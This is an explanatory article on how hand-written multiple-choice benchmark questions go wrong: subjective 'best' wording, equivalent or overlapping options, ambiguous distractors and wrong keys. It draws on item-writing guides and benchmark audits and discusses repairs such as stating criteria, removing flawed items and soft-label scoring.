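# Flawed questions in hand-written multiple-choice benchmarks: subjective wording, equivalent options and distractors that are also correct

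## What makes a multiple-choice question sound

A multiple-choice benchmark is a set of questions with listed answer options that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it knows or can work out. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917, and attributes its later spread to automatic scoring. Easy scoring also attracted language-model researchers. According to the paper, multiple-choice tasks make up 32% of HELM, a well-known suite of language-model tests, and 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Scores on such tests depend on each question having exactly one answer that deserves credit, and question writers fail to ensure this in a few recurring ways.

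### The parts of an item and the score

Here is a simple question about metals:

Which of these metals has the highest density at room temperature?

- A. Aluminium
- B. Copper
- C. Iron
- D. Tin

Test developers call a question and its options an *item*. The *stem* is the part that asks the question. The *key* is the option that the benchmark scores as correct, here copper. The other three options are *distractors*, wrong answers meant to tempt someone who does not know the answer. The key is clearly correct here, because a cubic centimetre of copper weighs about 9 grams, against just under 8 for iron, a little over 7 for tin and 2.7 for aluminium.

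Researchers once had a model score each option separately. They now usually show it the stem and all the options and ask for a choice, a practice that Balepur and colleagues connect with work by Robinson and Wingate in 2023. A program then compares the model's choice with the key and awards one point for a match:

accuracy = number of items where the model's choice matches the key ÷ number of items

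Random guessing on four-option items scores about 25%. The scoring program compares the model's choice only with the key, so the model loses the point if a well-informed answer differs from the key. Readers can't tell from the final percentage whether ignorance or a bad item caused the loss.

### One true option, or one best option

In the metals item, one option is true and the other three are false. The options in a *one-best-answer item* may all have some merit, but the key must be better than the rest by an agreed standard. US medical examiners rely on this format. *Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient with spreading muscle weakness and five candidate diagnoses, none of them absurd. The item works because experts would agree on which diagnosis is most likely and all five lie on a single scale from least to most likely. Some exam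 boards set a stricter rule. For veterinary specialists, ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025) require correct answers to be "absolutely correct".

The word "most" or "best" in the stem doesn't by itself make a question flawed. *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning* (Haladyna, 2022) includes a model item about the most economical way to travel from Ankara to Istanbul, which can be answered by comparing fares. The same article lists "Which country offers the best kebabs?" as an example of what not to write.

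### Who writes the items

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, sorted twelve benchmarks by origin. Crowdworkers, who are paid small amounts for short online tasks, wrote five of them, and four consist of questions from student exams. Of the other three, researchers wrote TruthfulQA's questions for their own paper, experts wrote SuperGPQA with help from a model, and a language model generated HellaSwag's wrong options.

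For *CommonsenseQA* (2018), researchers drew one source concept and three related target concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the links between them. Crowdworkers wrote three questions per set, one for each target, so every target served once as the key and twice as a distractor. Two more distractors brought each question to five options. The researchers had rejected random distractors because surface clues make them easy to eliminate. With related distractors, a worker has to find wording that fits one concept but excludes its close relatives, which can be harder than it looks.

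Expert writers have different incentives. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions, 24% of them multiple-choice, from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone with an accepted question. They also required precise, unambiguous questions with answers that experts in the field would accept, and banned "subjective interpretations".

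Old exam questions have usually been edited before researchers collect them. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues used language models to check questions against a 19-rule rubric from education. They found far fewer writing flaws in exam-based benchmarks than in crowdsourced or machine-generated ones. Among the benchmarks not based on exams, SuperGPQA, which experts and a model produced together, had the fewest flaws. However, more of the exam questions were already online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites, so they may have been in models' training data. A team that writes new questions avoids much of this leakage but has to do the editing itself.

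### The condition for a sound item

An item is sound if, under every reasonable reading of the stem, informed people using a shared standard prefer the key to each distractor.

In educational testing, *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2019) calls for exactly one best answer and for options that are alike in kind and do not overlap. The choice should be easy for people who understand the concept, and the distractors should attract people who do not. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) checks for rival answers by giving a language model the item with its key and asking whether any other option is "ALSO a fully correct answer". Partly true options do not count, which suits one-best-answer items because their distractors may have some merit. However, the check does not test whether the key itself has any agreed claim to be best.

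Who counts as "informed" depends on the subject. For a question about a diagnosis, it means physicians, and for one about everyday life, it means nearly any adult who knows the setting. "Reasonable" excludes readings that someone would find only by looking for objections. Neither word has a set threshold, so reviewers will disagree about whether borderline items pass.

An item can fail the condition in four ways. It has a *subjective superlative* if the stem asks for the "best" or "most" of something and informed people share no standard for ranking the options, even when they read the stem the same way. If they do share a standard, the item has *equivalent options* when a distractor means the same as the key or answers the stem equally well, and nothing in the item favours either. The key is simply wrong if a distractor is a better answer on every reasonable reading of the stem. The item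 has an *ambiguous distractor* if the key is the best answer on the reading the writer had in mind, but a distractor is correct on another reading or in a circumstance the writer overlooked.

### Spoiling the metals item

Small edits to the metals item produce each fault, and copper can stay the key throughout.

The stem "Which of these metals is best for making a saucepan?" is subjective. Plenty of cooks would choose copper because it spreads heat fastest. Others would choose iron, which holds its heat, or aluminium, which is light and cheap. They might agree on these facts and still disagree about the answer, because the stem doesn't specify how much each property matters. More knowledge of metals would not help a model pick the expected answer, which depends on the writer's taste.

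Restoring the original stem and replacing tin with "the element with atomic number 29" makes options B and D both mean copper. A model that picks D has shown at least as much knowledge of chemistry as one that picks B, but it scores nothing. A test-taker who notices the duplication may rule out both options, because only one can be the key. Options can also be equally correct without being synonyms. On the original list, "Which of these metals is denser than tin?" has two correct answers, copper and iron. Overlapping options cause a similar problem. In a poor item from McGill's *Guidelines for writing MCQs*, the options for an age period include infancy, the preschool period and "before adolescence", so if either of the narrower periods is right, the broad one is right as well.

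The question "Which of these metals is the heaviest?", asked with the original four options, has an ambiguous distractor. The writer is thinking of equal volumes and marks copper as correct. A chemist may think of atoms and choose tin, because a tin atom has nearly twice the mass of a copper atom. Unlike the saucepan question, this one has a definite answer under each reading. Haladyna gives a geography example, "In Turkey, which river is the longest?" The key is the Kızılırmak, and the distractors are the Euphrates and Tigris, long rivers that Turkey shares with other countries. A student who takes the question to mean the longest river that flows through Turkey will pick the Euphrates, and Haladyna concedes that the item may count as a trick.

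A question's flaw doesn't always fit a single category. Balepur and colleagues give an example in which Ash fails a test, retakes it and passes, and the question asks how Ash will feel. The options are relieved, accomplished and proud. The keyed answer is "accomplished", but people who rated the options found another one more plausible. The flaw could be in the standard for a correct answer, since the story doesn't establish how Ash feels, or in the options, which are very close in meaning. The diagnosis matters mostly for choosing a repair. A writer can state a criterion, replace an option, or add a detail that rules out the unwanted reading. For the Ash question, adding a detail might well be enough.

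### Wrong keys, giveaways and hard questions

A question with a wrong answer key also fails the condition, though its wording may be fine. If the benchmark listed iron as the answer to the original metals question, changing the keyed letter would fix it, but no such change would fix the saucepan question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same distinction, with one category for questions whose phrasing allows several valid interpretations and another for incorrect answer keys. A third category covers grading issues, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Such issues are rare with multiple-choice questions because the program only has to match a letter.

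Clues that give the answer away have the opposite effect, because they let students answer correctly without knowing the subject. McGill gives the example "Albert Einstein was a:" with the options anthropologist, astronomer, ecologist and mathematician. Only "mathematician" fits the article "a", so a student who has never heard of Einstein can get it right. The item still meets the condition, because the key is the best of the four options. Billings and colleagues divide technical flaws into those that add difficulty unrelated to the subject and those that help "testwise" people, who are good at taking tests. Subjective superlatives, equivalent options and ambiguous distractors belong to the first group.

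A multiple-choice question can be very difficult without being flawed. Phan and colleagues print one about a random process on a graph. It defines what makes a class of graphs "well-behaved", and test-takers must choose which of five classes qualifies. Few people could answer it, but exactly one option meets the stated definition. Examiners measure difficulty by the share of test-takers who answer correctly, but that share can be low for both hard questions and flawed ones. If 30 per cent answer correctly, most people may lack the knowledge, or those who have it may be split between two defensible options.

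### How item writing got its rules

Educational testing took decades to write such rules down systematically. Rodriguez, in *Selected Response Item Development*, dates empirical research on item writing to the early 1920s but describes it as limited, and notes that early practitioners called item writing an art. In 1989 Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing published a taxonomy of rules, which the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* presents as a list of 43. Several address the faults above: avoid items based on opinions, keep options from overlapping, word the stem so that examinees know exactly what it asks, and "make sure there is one and only one correct option". The list also recommends plausible distractors, including true statements that do not answer the question, and a writer who follows that advice risks writing a second correct option. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez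 (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, arrived at 31 guidelines after checking them against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. A later review, *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, proposes cutting these to 13 and finds that efforts to make writers follow the guidelines have brought no sustained improvement.

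Exam writers still break item-writing rules. In *The Art and Science of Item Writing*, Schmauder, Daugherty and colleagues (2025) cite one study that found flaws in 47.3% of the items on ten nursing exams and another that found them in 51.8% of 187 pharmacy items. They point to teachers' lack of training and time as reasons. Many benchmark builders take fewer precautions than a school would. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets for BenchMarker and found no reported quality control for 23% of them.

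## Questions that ask for the best or the most

The Schreyer Institute's version of Haladyna and Downing's rules accepts both best-answer and correct-answer formats, but even specialists have trouble keeping opinion out of best-answer items. In the same article where he rejects a question about the best kebabs, Haladyna includes sample items about the most beautiful of four Turkish cities and the most comfortable way to travel to Istanbul.

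### What a superlative needs

Linguists call an adjective *gradable* if the property it describes comes in degrees. *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021) gives "tall" as the classic example and "prime" as a classic non-gradable adjective. "Mary is tall" is true only if Mary's height reaches a threshold that depends on context, such as whether she is in a nursery or on a basketball team. But anyone can pick the tallest of four people without setting such a threshold.

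A superlative needs a set of things to compare and a dimension to compare them on, and often a time, a place or a population. The original metals item specifies the set (the four listed metals), the dimension (density) and the condition (room temperature). Haladyna's question about the longest river in Turkey leaves open which length counts.

A question that asks for the "best" option usually also needs to state a purpose. In an example from Osterlind (2002), Ted's old car has broken down, repairs would be expensive, and he must have a car to get to work. Test-takers must choose "the best way for Ted to proceed", but they can't tell whether the problem to solve is the car or the commute. Osterlind revised the question to specify the best way to get to work tomorrow and added that Ted can't afford the repair. The new options are walking, buying a new car, repairing the old car at any price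 and getting a lift from a co-worker, which is the only one that fits the facts.

A question can name a clear dimension for ranking its options and still be flawed because the stem omits the facts needed to rank them. In another of Osterlind's examples, a man with $30,000 in savings wants to buy the grocery store where he works, and test-takers must pick the most likely result. Likelihood is a clear dimension, but without any information about the store's finances, test-takers can't tell whether he is more likely to double his money or go out of business.

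### When one word covers several qualities

"Healthiest", like "best for making a saucepan", covers several qualities, whereas density is a single quantity. For example, the question "Which of these snacks is the healthiest?" might offer almonds, an apple, plain yoghurt and potato crisps. The table gives each snack an illustrative score out of 10 for calories, protein and fibre. The last three columns show the totals under different weightings, with the weights listed in that order.

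| Snack | Few calories | Protein | Fibre | 60/20/20 | 40/40/20 | 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds | 2 | 8 | 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 | **6.6** |
| Apple | 9 | 1 | 8 | **7.2** | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Yoghurt | 9 | 7 | 0 | 6.8 | **6.4** | 6.0 |
| Crisps | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Each total is a weighted average:

total = (weight of calories × calorie score) + (weight of protein × protein score) + (weight of fibre × fibre score)

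People can accept every score in the table and still choose different foods. Someone trying to lose weight might use the first weighting and choose the apple, someone building muscle might use the last and choose the almonds, and someone who cares equally about calories and protein would choose the yoghurt.

The crisps never come first, whatever the weights. The apple's and the yoghurt's scores average 9, 4 and 4, which is higher than the crisps on all three qualities, so at least one of those two snacks always outscores the crisps. Crisps are therefore a safe distractor here, and the ambiguity is among the other three options. An item that asks for the "best" of something is sound if the key comes first under every weighting that informed people would consider reasonable, even if they disagree about which weighting to use.

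Philosophers use the term *faultless disagreement* for disputes, typically about taste, in which two people seem to contradict each other but neither is mistaken. Some philosophers doubt that such disputes exist. On one view, the dieter and the bodybuilder each mean only "healthiest for my purposes", so they don't really disagree. A benchmark builder doesn't have to settle this, because on either view the answer key records only the question writer's priorities.

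### Why medical examiners can ask for the best answer

Medical exams use many superlatives, and their organisers recommend them. *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2022), from NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells writers to include words such as "most" or "best" so that only one answer is correct. Guidelines on ACVIM's website say that the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) uses only single-best-answer questions, partly because the format allows more questions about clinical judgement.

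The guide by Billings and colleagues comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), whose exams also contain only one-best-answer items. In the guide's item about spreading muscle weakness, "likely" has one meaning, and the case description gives experts the facts they need to rank the five diagnoses. The patient had a respiratory infection ten days earlier, the weakness is the same on both sides, and the reflexes are gone. Guillain-Barré syndrome, the keyed answer, is the most likely diagnosis, and poliomyelitis is the least likely.

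The guide contrasts this with "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?", a question about a joint disease. Its options concern heredity, pain, frequency in women and response to a drug. The stem contains no superlative, but the item still fails because test-takers have to decide whether one statement is truer than another when the statements have no common scale.

Items that ask for every true option also require test-takers to decide how true a statement has to be before it counts. One of the guide's examples gives the incidence of cystic fibrosis as 1 in 2,000, and experts would want to know whether that means in the United States and among all ethnic groups. According to NBME, reviewers rewrite or discard such items far more often than items in other formats. A best-answer item avoids the problem because test-takers only have to rank the options, just as they could pick the tallest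 person in a group without deciding what height counts as tall.

Writers can also check their own questions with the guide's "cover-the-options" rule. A test-taker should usually be able to answer after reading the case and the question, with the options covered. In the guide's example, a 58-year-old man has a swollen, painful knee and laboratory findings that point to pseudogout. The question asks for the most appropriate drug treatment, and the key is ibuprofen.

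A physician might hesitate over that key. One of the options is betamethasone, a steroid, and steroid injections are also a standard treatment for such attacks. The man's diabetes and high blood pressure count against ibuprofen, though steroids can raise blood sugar. "Most appropriate" combines effectiveness with several kinds of risk, as "healthiest" combines calories with protein. Treatment guidelines can settle many of these trade-offs, but an item writer still has to check that they settle the one in the question.

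Covering the options is a useful test, but it can reject sound questions and pass flawed ones. The metals question is sound but fails, because someone who can't see the list might reasonably answer "osmium". "What is the best comedy film ever made?" is flawed but can pass, because everyone can name a film, even though they will name different ones. The test is more informative if several experts take it separately and the writer compares their answers.

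### Best-answer items in benchmarks

NCCPA recommends adding "of the following" to the stem, which limits the comparison to the listed options. A "none of the above" option removes that limit, and NBME warns that a knowledgeable test-taker then has to weigh the intended answer against everything the writer left out. For a question about drug treatment, NBME's guide suggests replacing it with "No pharmacotherapy is indicated at this time", which commits the test-taker to a specific decision.

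*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) makes existing benchmarks harder by replacing one option in each question with "None of the above". When the correct answer is removed from an ordinary question, "None of the above" becomes correct, but in a best-answer question the second-best option may become correct instead. Elhady et al. used this difference to define best-answer questions and labelled a sample of 1,000 questions by hand. Best-answer questions made up 17.3% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 12.3% of those from its harder successor MMLU-Pro, 3.8% of those from CommonsenseQA and 3.3% of those from TruthfulQA.

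These figures show how common the format is, and many of the questions may be sound. One science question that Elhady and colleagues classified as best-answer asks which change would most likely reduce the population of a plant that grows best in damp habitats. The options are weeks of rain, a year of drought, a cold July and a warm January. Any of them might do some harm, but drought is the clear choice for a plant that grows best in damp conditions.

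Some evidence also suggests that superlatives alone don't make questions harder for models. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each, and grouped the questions by how many answers were wrong. With other features held constant, questions containing a superlative had about 10% lower odds of being in a group with more wrong answers, while questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds.

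The result fits the medical examiners' experience, but it is weak evidence about whether the answer keys were right, because Watson and colleagues judged correctness against those same keys. A model that shares the question writers' tastes would look accurate, which may be why questions marked as subjective also had slightly lower odds of error.

### The walking stick

The call for questions for Global PIQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, contains a superlative of the vaguest kind. MRL (2025), the workshop that issued the call, gave contributors this sample item:

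What's the best material for a DIY walking stick?

- A. A discarded tree branch
- B. A discarded lead pipe

The keyed answer is the branch. The stem doesn't specify whether "best" means lightest, strongest, cheapest or easiest to work, but that doesn't matter for these two options. A lead pipe 90 centimetres long and 2.5 centimetres wide, with walls half a centimetre thick, weighs about 3 kilograms, roughly ten times as much as a branch of the same size. Lead is also soft and poisonous. The pipe's one advantage is that it won't rot, but no sensible walker would choose it for that reason. The archived page from MRL labels the item "materials knowledge", which is a fair description of what it tests.

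Adding "a discarded bamboo pole" as a third option would spoil the question. Bamboo is light, stiff and straight, but a solid branch may withstand knocks better, and a fork at the top can serve as a handle. The choice may also depend on where the reader lives, since bamboo is easier to find in rural Vietnam than in Finland. The lead pipe would still be wrong, but the answer would depend on how the writer ranks the other two, so changing the key to bamboo wouldn't help.

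The instructions to contributors partly conflict. According to *Global PIQA* (2025), the organisers asked for two solutions that were as similar as possible, with one unambiguously correct and the other unambiguously incorrect. They also told writers to avoid wrong solutions "so absurd" that the answer is extremely obvious. The lead pipe is clearly wrong, but a reviewer could easily call it absurd. A writer who looks for a more tempting material will soon arrive at something like bamboo. Adding options increases the risk that a supposedly wrong one is also correct. Part of the finished benchmark, which native speakers checked, has four solutions per question, so the writers had to find three wrong ones each time.

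### Is the format wrong for subjective matters?

Balepur and colleagues, in their 2025 critique of multiple-choice testing, argue that careful wording can't fully solve the problem because "pick the best answer" is too rigid a task for subjective matters. The format gives credit for only one answer, but researchers use it to test everyday reasoning, morals and culture, where several options may be right depending on the person or the situation. Balepur and colleagues cite a study in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time. They conclude that multiple choice is best suited to testing comprehension and checking objective facts.

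A test's instructions can make this worse. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) reproduces two common prompts for multiple-choice tests, one requesting the "single, most likely answer choice" and the other telling the model to choose the best answer. Neither prompt lets a model answer that two options are equally good. *SATA-BENCH* instead lets models select every option that applies. This suits questions with several clearly true answers, but when the options differ by degree, someone must decide how good an option has to be, which is the same difficulty that medical examiners had with true-false items.

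Multiple-choice scoring is consistent, but it reproduces any subjective judgement in the answer key. *MatQnA* (2025), a benchmark about analysing materials, combines multiple-choice and open-ended questions and says that the multiple-choice questions allow objective, standardised scoring that reduces subjectivity. This is true of the comparison between a model's answer and the key. Every laboratory that runs the saucepan question will compute the same score from the same answers, but that score still depends on the writer's preference for copper.

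Choosing a diagnosis on a medical exam takes judgement, but physicians can still agree on which one is most likely. Whether a question has a defensible answer key therefore depends on its wording and on the standards of people who know the subject, so benchmarks needn't avoid whole fields such as morals or everyday reasoning. Most people would agree, for example, that pushing a stranger into traffic is worse than arriving late for lunch. Balepur and colleagues leave room for such questions by calling for extra care in writing them.

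However, teachers can rely on a shared standard that benchmark builders often lack. One of McGill's model items asks for "the best indication of high morale in a supervisor's unit", and the intended answer appears to be that employees willingly put group objectives first. Students who have taken a management course may know which definition of morale the teacher has in mind, but a benchmark gives a language model the question without the course.

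The alternatives that Balepur and colleagues propose also have problems. One alternative is to remove the options and have the model write a short answer. They acknowledge that a single short answer doesn't suit subjective questions either, and that items beginning "Which of these best..." can't be converted because they depend on the list. They also propose having models choose an option and explain the choice, so that a strong explanation can earn partial credit even if the answer differs from the key. That would help the cook who picks iron for a good reason, but someone has to decide what makes an explanation good, and Balepur and colleagues say that suitable measures still need to be developed.

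### Four repairs and what they change

The most direct fix is to state the criterion. Anyone can look up the answer to "Which of these snacks has the most protein per 100 grams?" But this question tests less than the original was meant to, because the model no longer has to work out which qualities matter. Medical examiners test more of that judgement by describing a case from which the criterion can be inferred. A snack question could do the same by describing a person with a particular illness and diet, as long as the details clearly favour one option.

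A writer can also cite a source for the judgment. UC Santa Cruz's *Guide to Writing Short Answer and Select-Response Items* rejects "What is the best comedy film ever made?" and offers a question about the greatest American film according to the American Film Institute. The new question has a checkable answer, but it tests whether someone remembers the institute's verdict. A model could remember that without knowing anything else about the films, and a film historian may never have seen the list. The question also needs to give the source's date, because rankings can change. Critics polled by the British magazine *Sight and Sound* put *Citizen Kane* first in 2002, *Vertigo* in 2012 and *Jeanne Dielman* in 2022.

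Specifying a place and date works for questions about facts that vary. Haladyna's question about the most economical way to travel from Ankara to Istanbul needs a date because fares change, and a question about the most common inherited disease needs a population. The repaired question tests knowledge of a particular time and place, which may be narrower than the writer wanted. Adding a date doesn't settle matters of taste, since people can still disagree about whether *Young Frankenstein* or *Blazing Saddles* was the best comedy film of 1974.

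The remaining repair is to ask what a named group reports. UC Santa Cruz also gives an example of this, a question about the retirement investment that counsellors most recommend to young investors. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) describes a version for benchmarks that uses international opinion surveys and takes the most popular answer in each country as the key for that country. In the paper's example, 69% of Belgian respondents chose option C, while 54% of French respondents chose A and 35% chose C, so the correct answer is C for Belgium and A for France.

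Such a question has a factual answer even if the underlying matter is pure opinion. It measures how well a model predicts a group's answers, which is a different skill from giving good advice or having sound judgement. Reducing the survey to one correct answer also loses information. For France, a model scores zero whether it answers C or D, although 35% of respondents chose C and only 2% chose D. Researchers can preserve that difference by having the model estimate the share of people who chose each option and scoring how close it comes.

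## Options that fit equally well

The French survey respondents chose different answers because they held different opinions, but even test-takers who agree completely can pick different answers when two options are right.

### How options come to be equivalent

Two options are most plainly equivalent when one paraphrases the other. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by language models to MMLU questions, and Balepur and colleagues found one that repeats the key. The question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and the added distractor is "does not change". A test-taker can get the physics right (an alpha particle carries away two protons, for example, and two beta decays put two back) and still have to guess which wording is marked correct. Accuracy fell, but only because the tested models split between the two options. The same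 mistake is easy to make with numbers, since equal values such as 0.5 and ½, or 100 °C and 212 °F, look different on the page.

Near-synonyms share a core meaning but differ in tone or emphasis. Suppose an item asks which word describes a person who is careful with money, and offers "frugal", "thrifty", "lavish" and "reckless". "Frugal" and "thrifty" fit the stem equally well. Replacing "thrifty" with "stingy" would help only a little, because stingy people are careful with money too. If the stem also asked for a disapproving word for such a person, "stingy" would be the only correct answer.

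One option can also contain another, as in McGill's item about age periods. In an example from Palta and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, a question from CommonsenseQA about the location of a dime store, an old type of shop for cheap goods, offers both a mall and a commercial building. Every mall is a commercial building, and a broad option can never be less likely than a narrow one that it contains:

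P(broad option) ≥ P(narrow option)

If one option is a narrower version of another, the broad option is true whenever the narrow one is. Test-takers who follow this logic will always pick the broad option, while those who expect a good answer to be informative will pick the narrow one. The pair causes no ambiguity if the narrow option is false.

Numerical ranges overlap when a writer chooses the endpoints carelessly. An adult human typically has 206 bones, which falls within both "150 to 250" and "200 to 300". Ranges that share only an endpoint, such as "100 to 200" and "200 to 300", are both correct only if the answer is exactly 200.

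Options with different meanings can also fit equally well. In a hypothetical item, Sam comes home to a flooded kitchen, and the question is what Sam will do first. The options are to turn off the water, look for the leak or feed the cat. Sam can't both turn off the water first and look for the leak first, but the story gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Reviewers can find paraphrases, overlapping ranges and options contained in other options by comparing the options. For the flooded kitchen question, they also have to know how people behave, and if one action comes to mind first, they may not notice that another fits equally well.

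Such ties are common in HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the best continuation of a short passage and an early GPT model wrote the wrong continuations. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in the validation set. It flagged 8.0% for having several correct options and only 1.1% for having a wrong option marked as the best. Balepur and colleagues, who used other models as judges on a smaller sample, put the share with several correct answers at 18%. The gap is probably due largely to differences in how good a continuation must be before a judge counts it as correct.

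### Rating options one at a time

Palta and colleagues instead had people rate the answer options for 250 items from two older crowdsourced benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. Each item in Social IQa, from 2019, describes a social situation in a sentence or two and asks about someone involved, with three options. Raters saw a question with just one of its options and rated that option's plausibility on a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely". Five people rated each option, for a total of 5,000 ratings.

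In 22.4% of the items, the option with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct. When people saw all the options together and chose one, their votes split more often if the top-rated options had similar ratings. This would be expected if a small gap in ratings means that the options fit about equally well.

However, the 22.4% counts mismatches rather than ties. If two options are equally plausible and one of them is the key, the key will rank first about half the time by chance, so many tied items will show no mismatch. Some mismatches may also be noise. With five raters, a one-point change in one person's rating shifts the average by 0.2, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. In other mismatched items, the key may be wrong.

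Palta and colleagues therefore inspected items by hand. They found problems such as ambiguity, or a poor match between the question and its options, more often among the mismatched items than among the others. One item with a poor match is a sample they used in their prompts for language models. Ash saves a beehive because honey is good for you, and the question asks how others would feel as a result. The distractor "quite motivated" fits the question better than the key, "a friend of the environment", which describes Ash and isn't a feeling.

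Language models' accuracy on the mismatched items was low and varied widely. Each benchmark supplied fewer than 30 such items, so a single item could change a model's accuracy by more than three percentage points, and the general pattern is more trustworthy than any model's exact score. The items were also crowdsourced questions about everyday life, so they provide little evidence of how often experts write equivalent options.

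### The retaken test

The earlier example in which Ash passes a test on the second attempt comes from the same study. Its three options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". Relief is the end of a worry, a sense of accomplishment comes from finishing something difficult, and pride involves thinking well of oneself. But passing a retake can easily cause all three at once, and nothing in the story makes one stronger than the others.

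A writer who wants to keep "accomplished" as the key needs to add a detail that favours it over both "proud" and "relieved". A scholarship that depended on the result would favour "relieved" instead. A month of hard study would favour "accomplished" over "relieved", but it would support "proud" just as much. It may be simpler to replace "proud" with a feeling the story makes unlikely, such as "jealous", and then add the month of study. The repaired item would be easier, though some people would still choose "relieved".

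### Can people judge an option on its own?

Raters who see only one option can't compare it with the others, and the comparison seems to matter. In the items that Palta and colleagues studied, the top-rated option matched the vote on the full question only about 78% of the time, while the vote matched the key over 87% of the time. Since the top-rated option differed from the key in 22.4% of items, these figures imply that the vote matched the key in at most roughly 70% of those items and in more than 90% of the rest. So people who saw all the options chose the key in many of the items where another option had been rated higher separately.

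Some of those items may still be flawed. Seeing the options side by side can reveal a real difference between them, but it can also help people guess which answer the question writer had in mind. Someone who sees "accomplished" next to "relieved" may reason that the writer wanted the more positive word. If enough people reason this way, the keyed answer gets the most votes even though it is no better than the other option.

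A follow-up study, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), tested how stable the separate ratings are. It used the key and one random distractor from each of 100 earlier questions. GPT-4o wrote one argument for the plausibility of each option and one against it. People who saw an option with one or both arguments then gave 3,000 new ratings in total. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

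| Argument shown | Social IQa, key | Social IQa, distractor | CommonsenseQA, key | CommonsenseQA, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| For the option | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Against the option | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The arguments only pointed out circumstances that might hold, without adding facts about the situation. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the key is the bedroom. The argument against it is that people in many households share bedrooms. On Social IQa, keys with an argument against them scored slightly lower on average than distractors with an argument in their favour. A rater who thinks of an exception to the key and a reason to accept the distractor could therefore rank the distractor above the key.

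Arguments for the key made people rate it lower. The researchers suggest that defending something obvious may make people doubt it. Language models instead rated keys higher after reading an argument for them.

Keys still scored well above distractors when raters saw both arguments, so the ratings are informative about the options. They work best for screening items, since a wide gap between the key and the distractors suggests that an item is safe. If the gap is narrow, that is a reason to show people the whole question and ask what they would choose and why.

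A language model's choice on the full question can't show whether two options fit equally well. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models may pick the option that seems least wrong and may treat several options as correct.

### Delete the item or keep the disagreement

Many benchmark builders remove items with more than one good answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a clean-up of fifteen benchmarks that dropped ambiguous and badly written questions. One of them was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had apparently made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question. Deletion makes sense there because the aim was to find out whether models can be relied on never to fail. If a model gets 99% of a benchmark right and 1% of the items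 are ambiguous, nobody can tell whether it made any real mistakes.

Deleting flawed items can change what a benchmark covers, though. HellaSwag draws on video descriptions and how-to articles, and checks by Chizhov and colleagues flagged several correct options in 11.7% of the video items and 6.2% of the others. They warn that removing every item with a serious problem of any kind would eliminate most of the video items and leave mostly tutorials. Filtering can also leave other faults in place. In GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, Balepur and colleagues found several correct answers in 4% of items, down from 18% in HellaSwag, but grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

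Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, object on principle to deleting disputed cases. They argue against Bowman and Dahl, who proposed eliminating biases and artefacts from test data, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, who suggested testing only on examples that people agree about. Basile and colleagues reply that people disagree even about apparently objective matters, such as a word's part of speech. If researchers remove those cases, scores go up but the test no longer reflects the task.

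Their alternative is the kind of scoring suggested earlier for opinion surveys, with the whole spread of human answers as a *soft label*. A measure called cross-entropy compares the model's probabilities with the human shares:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of people who chose the option) × ln(model's probability for the option)

The sum runs over all the options, and a lower score is better. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people say Ash will feel accomplished, 40 say relieved and 10 say proud. A model that assigns probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% scores 0.94, the lowest possible value for this item. One that assigns 90%, 5% and 5% scores 1.55. Ordinary scoring would give both models the point because both give "accomplished" the highest probability, even though the second model's probability for it is far too high.

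Basile and colleagues cite a 2021 competition with five datasets of language and image tasks, in which models that took annotator disagreement into account nearly always had the best cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy rewards models for matching the spread of annotators' labels, this result shows only that models can learn to predict disagreement.

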